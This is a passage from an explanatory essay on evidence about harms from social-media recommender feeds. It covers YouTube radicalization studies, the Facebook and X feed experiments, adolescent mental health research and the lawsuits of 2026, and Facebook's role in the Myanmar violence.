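To find out what the recommender itself adds, a researcher needs to know what the same person would have watched without it. Neither kind of study had supplied that. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) built the comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took real viewing histories from a large American panel run by the research firm Nielsen, covering October 2021 to December 2022. They chose 125 histories of 120 videos each, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched far-right channels to varying degrees.
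2. For each history, four bots with their own Google accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube received the same evidence about each bot's tastes.
3. One bot went on to watch the real person's next 60 videos.
4. The other three stopped copying the person and watched only what YouTube recommended. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random sidebar video, and one took a random video from the homepage.
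5. The researchers gave every video a partisanship score based on its channel, and compared the bots.

They defined a person's preference for partisan videos as a difference:

preference = average score of the person's own choices − average score of the recommended videos

Suppose the person's next 60 videos average 0.20 and the recommended ones average 0.12. The preference is the difference, 0.08, which means the person watched videos further from the centre, on average, than those YouTube recommended. A negative number would mean the recommender was pulling the person further from the centre.

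The estimated preference was positive under all three rules, meaning that relying on the recommender led to less partisan viewing on average than people chose for themselves. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. An extra test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

In another experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist person's history. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 more videos. The homepage adjusted more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90.

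This is the best evidence available on YouTube's recommender, but it has gaps. The panel covered only desktop computers, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. An average can also hide a few people whom the recommender did push towards more extreme videos. The biggest gap is that the bots copied the tastes people had in 2021 and 2022. If YouTube's suggestions had helped to form those tastes years earlier, the method would still count them as the person's own preferences.

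### Why the years before 2019 are out of reach

These audits and panel studies all collected their recommendation data after January 2019, but the warnings were about YouTube before then. The comments in the 2019 audit go back further, but they don't show what YouTube had recommended to their writers. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that outsiders can't obtain the history of YouTube's recommendations. A bot that watches old videos today gets recommendations only from the current system. Hosseinmardi and colleagues wrote that testing the older system would mean recreating YouTube as it was, which they believed impossible.

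The viewers have changed too. Chen and colleagues pointed out that susceptible people may have found extremist channels through recommendations before 2019 and subscribed to them. In 2020 they would look like willing subscribers, and the rabbit-hole definition would exclude them.

Some indirect evidence favours the critics. YouTube's own figures imply that people watched much less borderline content through its recommendations, and simulations by other researchers during 2019 also found that it suggested problematic videos less often. Neither measures whether anyone became more extreme. The 2018 claim has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted, and probably won't be unless YouTube kept detailed records and releases them. The company corrected the product before anyone had measured the harm, which was good for viewers but removed the system that researchers needed to study.

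### Switching the ranked feed off: Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Researchers studying political opinion had an advantage over those studying YouTube, because they could ask people what they thought and randomly assign them to different feeds. In the largest early attempt, academics worked with Meta, then called Facebook, during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported one part of it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first, and left others on the ranked feed.

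After the change, people spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change.

Three companion papers came out at the same time. In a commentary titled *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) read the results as showing the limits of changing feeds as a way to reduce polarization. That is a fair reading, but the results do not establish that ranked feeds have no effect on opinion. All the users had been on Facebook or Instagram before the experiment began, and Facebook had by then ranked its feed by default for eleven years.

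### Switching it on: X in 2023

Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya suspected that first exposure to a ranked feed has a lasting effect, according to *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (PsyPost, 2026). They could test this without X's help because in 2023 its users could choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a newest-first "Following" tab. At the start of the experiment, about 76% of participants were using the ranked feed and 24% the newest-first feed.

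The researchers recruited active American users through the survey firm YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds. They paid people to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September 2023, and 4,965 people finished. The assignment switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others, while the rest kept their existing feed as a comparison for each group.

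| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calls criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |
| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |

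All the effects of switching on in the table are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. Switching on moved people 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on the separate scales for policy priorities, the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine. Republicans and independents accounted for most of this movement. Switching on did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

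Gauthier and colleagues explain their results by the accounts people follow. A browser extension saved the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each feed. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the ranked feed and 22% in the newest-first feed, while news organizations wrote 11% of the posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the newest-first feed. The ranking promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched to the ranked feed then began to follow more conservative activists. Because the newest-first feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, even there they would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. People who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts, so their feeds changed less than the switch suggests.

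Experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether fit this explanation. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized, and deactivating removed both the ranking and the posts from accounts they followed.

These results call for caution, partly because the people who began on the newest-first feed had chosen it and were older, whiter and more educated than the others. Reweighting the sample to match the two groups on such traits did not remove the difference between the effects of switching ranking on and off, but the groups may differ in ways the survey missed, such as a wish for control. Some of the newest-first users had probably already used the ranked feed at some point after 2016. The particular posts that X favoured in 2023, rather than ranking in general, may have moved them. The effects may also differ on a platform whose owner has other aims.

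The complaint is that a company's ranking rule shifted users' opinions on public questions when they had only chosen a way of sorting posts. The move to the right is not a harm in itself, and a move to the left would not be either.

### What a late experiment can miss

The X results give a reason why the Meta experiment could have found nothing even if the feed had changed opinions earlier. Let E be the full effect of a ranked feed on someone's opinions, and p the share of that effect that remains after the person leaves the feed. Then:

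effect measured by switching off = (1 − p) × E

If a ranked feed shifts political opinion by 0.12 standard deviations and 90% of that shift remains after the feed is switched off, an experiment that switches it off will measure a difference of 0.012, which a study of a few thousand people cannot distinguish from zero. The feed has already changed both the people who stay on it and the people who leave it. Measuring the full effect requires a comparison with people who never had the feed, and they become scarce once a company makes it the default.

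The Meta result is consistent with a lasting early effect but also with no effect, so it doesn't prove that Facebook's feed changed anyone's opinions. The Meta and X results may also differ partly because of the questions asked. The X experiment also found no change in partisanship or in hostility towards the other party, but it did find shifts in views on policy and current events, which are probably easier to change.

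The best time to test whether ranking changed political opinions was the year each company introduced it. Twitter kept some randomly chosen users on the old feed after 2016, and a later study used this group to show that the ranking favoured right-wing content. But the study compared the posts people saw and did not measure their opinions.

### Dating the two harms

In 2011, the activist Eli Pariser argued in *The Filter Bubble* that personalized feeds narrow what people see. This was a general warning, made before Twitter had a ranked feed, so the date is only approximate for Twitter.

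The European Union officially recognized these possible harms in its Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that their services, including their recommender systems, pose to public security, civic discourse and elections. Lawmakers considered the risks serious enough to act on, but they did not find that recommender systems had caused extremism or changed political opinion.

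| | YouTube and extremism | Facebook and political opinion | Twitter (X) and political opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass adoption | 2006 | 2008 | 2011 |
| Ranking by predicted engagement | 2012, with watch time | 2009 | 2016 |
| First public warning | 2013 | 2011 | 2011, in general terms |
| First measurement | 2019 | 2023, no effect found | 2026 |
| Official recognition | 2022, as a risk | 2022, as a risk | 2022, as a risk |
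| Corrective action | 2019 | not yet reached | not yet reached |
| Evidence delay | 13 years | 15 years | 15 years |
| Evidence delay counted from ranking | 7 years | 14 years | 10 years |
| Recognition delay | 16 years | 14 years | 11 years |

The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not depend on profiling the user. The ranked feed can remain the default, so the table marks corrective action on political opinion as not yet reached. The Meta and X experiments tested a similar change, and in both, turning off the ranking had no measurable effect on the opinions of people already used to the ranked feed.

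## Social media and adolescent mental health

About fifteen years passed between the first warning that social media harms young people's mental health and a binding change to the products. Researchers could have measured the harm much sooner, because the data used in one of the best studies of it existed by 2008.

### The first warning and the first measurements

In March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics published guidance on social media that described "Facebook depression", meaning depression that develops when teenagers spend a great deal of time on social networks. This can reasonably be considered the first public warning, three years after Facebook reached 100 million users, though the evidence for the condition was thin at the time.

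Two small studies followed in 2013, with conflicting results. Ethan Kross, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and colleagues texted 82 young adults five times a day for two weeks. The more they used Facebook, the worse they felt the next time they answered. Lauren Jelenchick and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin surveyed 190 students and found no link between social network use and depression. These studies put the evidence delay for Facebook at five years.

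Neither study could show whether Facebook lowers people's mood or low mood leads people to use Facebook. Something else could also cause both, such as a break-up that leaves someone depressed and with more free evenings to spend online. To rule out explanations other than Facebook, researchers needed a group of otherwise similar young people who could not get it.

### Facebook's arrival on American campuses

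Such a group existed in 2004 and 2005. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted other colleges a few at a time, accepting only people with an email address from a listed college. It expanded gradually because it had limited server capacity, wanted to seem exclusive and wanted new members to find people they already knew. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this staggered rollout to estimate Facebook's effect on students.

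The economists first had to work out when each college got access to Facebook. Earlier researchers had published the dates for the first 100 colleges. For another 675, the economists used the Wayback Machine, an online archive of old web pages, to look up Facebook's front page, which listed the newest colleges until spring 2005. The archive had saved that page every day and a half on average, so the dates should be right to within about two days.

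Their second source was the National College Health Assessment, a survey that the American College Health Association ran twice a year. The economists used all seventeen waves from spring 2000 to spring 2008, with more than 430,000 responses. Students reported how often in the past year they had felt hopeless, very sad or too depressed to function, whether they had considered suicide, and whether they had received a diagnosis, therapy or medication for depression. The economists combined these answers into one index of poor mental health. The association added the semester when each college got Facebook and removed anything that could identify the college.

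Comparing students before and after Facebook's arrival would not have been enough, because their mental health was changing for other reasons too. Comparing colleges with and without Facebook would have been misleading as well, because Facebook started with selective colleges, whose students already reported worse mental health. The economists used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes:

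effect = change at colleges that gained Facebook − change over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same

Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 25% to 29% at a college that gained Facebook during the year, and from 22% to 24% at one that did not. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points. This calculation removes both the first college's higher starting rate and the two-point rise that the colleges shared.

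The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at both colleges. Nobody can observe that directly, but Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that mental health at the colleges had been diverging in the semesters before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time because they had enrolled in different years. Students with longer exposure tended to have worse mental health.

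Facebook's arrival raised the index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.02 to 0.15, but excludes zero. Three other versions of the calculation gave 0.077, 0.124 and 0.137.

To translate this into cases, the economists gave more than 500 students both the survey's questions and the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and used the answers to predict which students in the original survey would have counted as depressed. Facebook raised the predicted share of students with depression by about two percentage points, from 25%. At a college with 10,000 students, that is about 200 more students. The share with generalized anxiety disorder rose by about the same amount, from 16%.

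Diagnoses, therapy and use of antidepressants also rose among the students whose age, sex and other fixed traits put them at highest risk of mental illness, so the effect was not only a change in how people filled in a form. The economists also tested and ruled out the possibility that Facebook had merely made students more willing to admit to mental illness.

The likely cause is social comparison. The effect was larger among students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. These students were therefore more likely to see pictures of a social life they were missing. Facebook's arrival also changed what students believed about their classmates' drinking, but not what they believed about other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time. Braghieri and colleagues found no significant evidence that disruptive internet use was responsible.

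The study's main weakness is that the Facebook of 2004 to 2006 was very different from today's apps. It had no News Feed for nearly all of that period, and no Like button or short videos at all. The effect on anorexia and bulimia was close to zero, but that is weak evidence about Instagram, where pictures are the main content. The survey covered college students, not 13-year-olds, and only about 37% of those who received it replied. It also did not record who had an account, so the estimate covers everyone on campus, including the 15% or so who had not joined.

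Braghieri and colleagues also calculated that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. This figure is much less certain than the others because they assumed that Facebook's effect stayed the same for fifteen years and did not build up with use. Their results on length of exposure cast doubt on the second assumption.

### Why the study came fourteen years late

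The survey data end in spring 2008, and difference-in-differences was already a standard method in economics, so someone could have published much the same result in 2009. The economists' analysis appeared as a working paper in 2021 and in a journal in 2022.

The gap probably arose because few people were looking for an effect. As with the arrest ads Sweeney studied, someone had to suspect a pattern before the data were useful. Secrecy partly explains the gap for skewed job ads, but here the dates were on public web pages, and a health association held the survey and agreed to match the two. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, so the trend that made the question urgent became visible only gradually.

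The same approach would be hard to repeat for newer apps because Instagram and TikTok never opened college by college. It would also be hard to extend to Facebook's later years. Nearly every American college had Facebook by the end of 2005, which left no comparison group, and a 2008 revision of the survey makes later answers hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Paying people to leave

Researchers can study an app's effects even after it is widely used by having people give it up. In autumn 2018, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues, including Braghieri, offered American adults $102 to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks, then randomly chose which of the willing ones to pay. Those chosen scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than those who were not, and they used Facebook less even after the experiment ended.

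A larger experiment, part of a joint project between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election, covered about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users. Staying off the platform for six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

These experiments have a better comparison group than any survey, but participants know they have given up Facebook and may report the improvement they think the researchers expect. Being paid may also improve their mood. The 2018 experiment excluded anyone who wanted more than $102 to give up Facebook, and these people may have been the most attached to it. Both experiments studied adults rather than adolescents.

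Someone who quits Facebook alone still has friends who organize their lives on it, so quitting may bring some isolation along with the relief. The college study instead measured the effect of a whole community joining. Its estimate for severe depression, 0.07 standard deviations, was nonetheless close to the 0.09 that the 2018 experiment found for feeling depressed. This suggests the harm comes mainly from a person's own use, though Braghieri and colleagues advise caution because the two studies differ in period, participants and method.

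### The dispute over average effects

Other researchers think the effects are too small to matter much. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, at the University of Oxford, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents. Results from such data depend on which questions researchers use and which other factors they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The association with well-being was more negative for wearing glasses than for using digital technology, and almost as negative for eating potatoes.

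This looks like a refutation of the college study, but the two sets of numbers are compatible. When some people have a product and others do not, the share of variation in mood that the product explains is roughly

share explained = p × (1 − p) × d²

where p is the share of people who have the product and d is its effect in standard deviations. If half of the students have Facebook and d is 0.085, the share explained is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.085² = 0.0018, or 0.18%. So an effect that adds 200 cases of depression at a college of 10,000 would explain less than half of Orben and Przybylski's upper figure. Most of the variation in people's mood comes from the rest of their lives, which is why a harm can affect many people and still explain very little of it.

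The calculation does not show that digital technology causes harm, because unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. Orben and Przybylski also grouped all digital technology together, including television and games. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues later reanalysed some of the same surveys and found stronger links for girls and for social media in particular.

Researchers have had a similar argument over experiments. In 2024 Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 of them and found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and Zachary Rausch, both at New York University, replied that the shortest experiments lower the average, because people who give up a habit for a few days may feel worse at first.

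Haidt and Rausch (2026) make the fullest case for large harm in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report. On what they call the "product safety question", they conclude that social media is unsafe, meaning that ordinary use puts adolescents at substantially higher risk of mental illness or regularly exposes them to serious harm. On the "historical trends question", they conclude that the spread of social media in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in depression and anxiety that followed in many Western countries.

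Some of Haidt and Rausch's evidence concerns undisputed harms, such as cyberbullying and sextortion (threatening to release a victim's sexual pictures). Other evidence comes from young people's own reports. In a Pew Research Center survey, 25% of teenage girls said social media harmed their mental health and 50% said it hurt their sleep, while 74% of all teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch set such benefits aside because a product can be unsafe even if most of its users like it.

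Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would want to give up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. If most other students on campus gave up the apps too, the average fell below zero, meaning the average student would have paid to be rid of them. If many people use an app mainly because everyone else does, an experiment that removes one person at a time will miss part of the harm.

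Much of the dispute comes from measuring different things, and both sides could be right about what they measured. Orben, Przybylski and Ferguson estimated how much the average person's mood changes with more or less social media use. Haidt and Rausch focus mainly on adolescents who spend five or more hours a day on social media (the average for American teenagers is close to five), and on harms such as sextortion that hardly affect an average mood score.

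They do conflict over the historical trend, where Haidt and Rausch's evidence is weakest. Haidt and Rausch argue that direct harm to millions of adolescents makes it more plausible that social media raised national rates of mental illness. But they accept that surveys and experiments run today cannot alone establish what caused a rise that began over a decade ago. The college study does use data from the years when the trend began, but it covers only college students, and its estimate of how much Facebook contributed to the trend is its least certain result.

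### The Surgeon General's advisory

In May 2023 Vivek Murthy, the US Surgeon General and the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, issued an advisory on social media and young people's mental health. In the advisory, which had no legal force, Murthy wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children and adolescents. He cited research in which teenagers who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. He also cited the college study, which a journal had published six months earlier.

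Murthy said the risk was serious enough to act on, but he did not say that social media had caused the national rise in depression. Counting to his warning, the recognition delay was 15 years from Facebook's mass adoption and 10 years from Instagram's. A British coroner had gone further in September 2022, when he found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. Counting to that finding instead would shorten each delay by a year.

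### The verdicts of March 2026

State attorneys general began investigating Meta in 2021, the year a former employee released its internal research on teenagers. By the end of 2023, 29 states had jointly sued the company in federal court, and New Mexico had brought its own case. Individual users had also sued.

Two juries ruled against Meta on 24 and 25 March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The first, in New Mexico, found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The second, in Los Angeles, found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing apps that harmed young people and for failing to warn of the dangers. It awarded $6 million to a young woman named Kaley, who said she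 had become addicted to the apps as a child.

A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the second verdict, as Law360 reported in *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. By mid-July, Meta and YouTube were both appealing, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

In August the judge in the New Mexico case ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. The company must pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. According to ABC News, the judge found that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations had helped make depression, anxiety, eating disorders and self-harm more common among young people and had added to their risk of suicide. Meta said it would appeal.

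### Meta's settlement with the states

The federal trial began in Oakland, California, later that month. On 26 August, the day after Instagram head Adam Mosseri testified, Meta settled with almost every state. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) lists New Mexico and Florida as the only exceptions. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

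Meta will pay up to about $18 billion over ten years under its agreement with attorneys general, according to its *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). About $12.7 billion of that is certain. Meta will pay the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok each adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and pay a matching amount.

The settlement also requires changes for users under 18:

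| Change on Facebook and Instagram | How it applies |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day across both apps | on by default, and only a parent can lift it |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | on by default |
| Most notifications muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. | on by default |
| Like counts hidden | on by default |
| Extreme makeup filters | Meta blocks them |
| Feed without personalized recommendations | a teenager or parent must choose it |
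| Videos that do not play automatically | a teenager or parent must choose it |

Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night-time block. The two-hour limit lasts five years, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026). The limit would drop to one hour and last ten years if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accepted comparable terms. An independent auditor and the states will assess whether the changes work.

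Most of the default changes limit when and how long teenagers use the apps. If the college study is right that the harm comes mainly from comparison with others, hiding like counts and blocking makeup filters may matter more than the time limit. Recommendations stay on by default. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, compared the time limit to rationing cigarettes in an interview for ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026). He believes the harm depends on what the apps deliver as well as how long teenagers use them. He rated the age checks more highly because they come with targets and independent testing.

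In 2024, Meta launched Teen Accounts on Instagram, which automatically apply protective settings to teenagers. Meta had made smaller changes before, but this was the first that clearly applied by default to teenagers across the app.

| Step | Year | Years after Facebook's mass adoption |
|---|---|---|
| First public warning, by the American Academy of Pediatrics | 2011 | 3 |
| First measurement, in two small studies that disagreed | 2013 | 5 |
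| First strong measurement of Facebook's arrival, the college study | 2022 | 14 |
| Official recognition, by the Surgeon General | 2023 | 15 |
| Corrective action, with Teen Accounts | 2024 | 16 |
| First binding changes, under the settlement | 2026 | 18 |

### What a verdict or a settlement establishes

A civil jury decides whether a claim about the parties in front of it is more likely true than not. The Los Angeles jury had to decide about Kaley, and the college figures show that average effects could not have settled her case. If Facebook raises the share of students with depression from 25% to 27% and protects nobody from depression, then it caused the depression of two of every 27 depressed students, or about 7%. For a depressed student about whom nothing else is known, the chance that Facebook was the cause is far below the 50% threshold in a civil case.

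A plaintiff needs evidence about her own life, such as how young she was when she started and how many hours she spent on the apps. The jury could be right or wrong about Kaley whether the average effect is tiny or large.

The New Mexico jury instead found that Meta hid the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. A company can break a law on unfair practices by misleading people about a risk, so the penalty reflects the number of violations, not the number of children who became ill. The judge's later nuisance ruling comes closest to a general finding, since it concerns rates of illness among young people in the state. But a judge has to choose between the two sides' experts, and a higher court may still disagree.

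Critics object to the verdicts on scientific and legal grounds. The technology-policy blog Techdirt argued in *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) that experts dispute the science. It also complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had got around Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, by relabelling decisions about other people's posts as product defects. The legal objection would stand even if social media were proved to cause depression, because it concerns who should pay.

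A settlement establishes less than a verdict. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and it had reasons to pay whether or not the claims were true. A company with a one-in-five chance of losing $100 billion can sensibly pay up to $20 billion to settle, even though it will probably win. By settling during the trial, the states also gave up the chance for a jury to weigh the evidence on harm to adolescents in several states.

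The next test case in Los Angeles also ended in settlements. Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). That left Snap, which owns Snapchat, as the only defendant, and it settled in early November 2026 (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*).

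## Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

The harm in Myanmar was easier to see than Facebook's effect on students' mental health, which took researchers years to detect, partly because nobody could see it in any single student. People in Myanmar could read posts calling for violence against Muslims and then watch the violence happen. Local groups and foreign researchers warned Facebook before most of the country was online, but the company made no substantial change until 2018, after the army had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh.

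### A country that came online through Facebook

Myanmar's military rulers restricted phones and the internet for decades. Only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet in 2012, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). In early 2013 a SIM card still cost hundreds of dollars. In August 2014 the Qatari company Ooredoo began selling SIM cards for about $1.50, and the Norwegian company Telenor followed within weeks.

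The best account of what happened next is *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy. BSR put the number of Facebook users in Myanmar at about 20 million in January 2018, 29% more than a year earlier, which implies about 15.5 million in January 2017. Many people had several accounts, but Facebook had almost certainly reached a quarter of the country's roughly 35 million adults, or about 9 million people, by the end of 2016, and perhaps in 2015. The delays below run from 2016 rather than 2008, the date used for Facebook worldwide, because Myanmar was almost entirely offline then.

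Most phones came with Facebook already installed, and shop owners often set up the buyer's account. BSR found that Myanmar had as many Facebook users as internet users. Many of them did not know how to use a browser or judge whether a page was genuine. Politicians, monks and government departments all posted on Facebook.

### Warnings from 2013 onward

In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian journalist who had reported on hate speech in Myanmar, privately warned a senior Facebook executive about it at the company's headquarters in California. By April 2014 the blogger Nay Phone Latt and other activists had launched Panzagar ("flower speech"), a public campaign against the hate speech spreading online, mainly on Facebook.

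Violence followed within three months. At the start of July 2014, a false accusation spread on Facebook that a Muslim tea-shop owner in Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city, had raped a Buddhist employee. Ashin Wirathu, a nationalist monk with a large following, shared it. A crowd gathered at the shop, and two men, one Buddhist and one Muslim, died in the riots. The president's office had no contact at Facebook, so it asked Chris Tun, a consultant at Deloitte, to reach the company, but he could not get through in time. The government blocked Facebook in the city, and the rioting subsided. It had also imposed a curfew, so it is unclear how much the block helped.

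Matt Schissler, an American researcher working in Myanmar, repeatedly discussed fake accounts and false rumours with Facebook staff during 2014. In May 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters in which he compared the risk from Facebook to that from the radio broadcasts that had encouraged killing in the Rwandan genocide.

These warnings look prescient partly because violence followed. Facebook presumably heard similar fears about other countries, and in 2013, with so few people in Myanmar online, a manager could reasonably have doubted that posts there mattered much. That doubt was much harder to justify after July 2014, when a single rumour led to two deaths.

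### The military campaign

The army carried out what it called "clearance operations" in northern Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived. The first wave, from October 2016 to February 2017, forced about 87,000 people to flee. Most of the refugees fled during the second, which began on 25 August 2017 after attacks by a Rohingya armed group. Soldiers killed civilians, raped women and girls, and burned villages. UN investigators later called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

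The army was also active on Facebook. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) summarizes the evidence before the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states. The court examined 43 pages that the military ran or had links to. Between July and December 2017, 36 of them published over 10,000 items of hate speech, or about three per page every two days. Some items called the Rohingya animals. The commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers.

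In a separate episode that September, chain messages on Messenger, Facebook's chat service, told Buddhists that Muslims would attack on 11 September and told Muslims that Buddhists would. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in an April 2018 interview that the company's systems had detected the messages. Six Myanmar organizations replied in an open letter that they had found the messages themselves and emailed Facebook, by which time the messages had circulated for days. Zuckerberg apologized.

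### Findings and corrections in 2018

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar in March 2017. A year later its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" and that in Myanmar "social media is Facebook, and Facebook is social media", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018).

The mission's written report, published on 27 August 2018, was more careful. In the main passage, quoted in Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), the mission called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate. It also judged Facebook's response slow and ineffective. The mission did not determine how much violence the posts had caused, and asked for an independent examination of that question.

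Silicon Republic reported that Facebook acted the same day, removing 18 accounts and 52 pages and banning 20 people and organizations, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. Some of the pages had posed as independent news or opinion sites while promoting the army's views.

A month earlier, in July 2018, the company had changed its worldwide rule on false information. Until then it had generally shown false stories lower in the feed instead of deleting them, so a rumour like the one in Mandalay could stay up if it contained no threats. Under the new rule, moderators could delete false information that someone had created or shared to contribute to violence.

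BSR worked on the assessment from May to September 2018, visiting Myanmar twice and consulting about 60 people there. Facebook published it on 5 November. Warofka, a Facebook product policy manager, agreed in the announcement, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence offline. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objected that news outlets had treated the assessment as an admission of guilt, perhaps because of the announcement, although BSR's findings were much milder.

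The criticism is fair, though BSR had not set out to judge the past and described its work as neither an audit nor a fact-finding mission. It devoted much of the text to Myanmar's laws, prejudices and low digital literacy, and quoted one interviewee as saying, "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem."

### A late warning and a late response

The usual delays make this case look quick. Two other subtractions separate the time people took to notice the harm from the time the company took to act:

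warning delay = year of first public warning − year of mass adoption = 2014 − 2016 = −2 years

response delay = year of corrective action − year of first public warning = 2018 − 2014 = 4 years

If Callan's private meeting counts as the warning, the warning delay is −3 years and the response delay is 5 years. Dating mass adoption to 2015 instead would make the warning delay −2 years and leave the response delay unchanged.

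| Step | Year | Years after mass adoption in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| First private warning to Facebook | 2013 | −3 |
| First public warning | 2014 | −2 |
| First measurement, of hateful posts only | 2018 | 2 |
| Official recognition, by the UN mission | 2018 | 2 |
| Corrective action | 2018 | 2 |

The measurement comes from an analysis by the researcher Raymond Serrato, which the *Guardian* published in April 2018. Serrato examined about 15,000 posts by supporters of a Buddhist nationalist group and found that likes, comments and shares rose by about 200% when the violence began in August 2017. Anger at the armed group's attacks could explain the rise, so the analysis does not show that the posts led anyone to violence. The UN mission is an investigative body, not a regulator or court. If recognition requires a court ruling, the delay is ten years, ending with the International Court of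 Justice's ruling in November 2026.

### Why Facebook took so long to act

In mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). It had 60 reviewers who could read Burmese by August 2018 and 99 by November, or about one for every 200,000 accounts. Amnesty International says the company has never disclosed how many reviewers it had during the killings of 2017.

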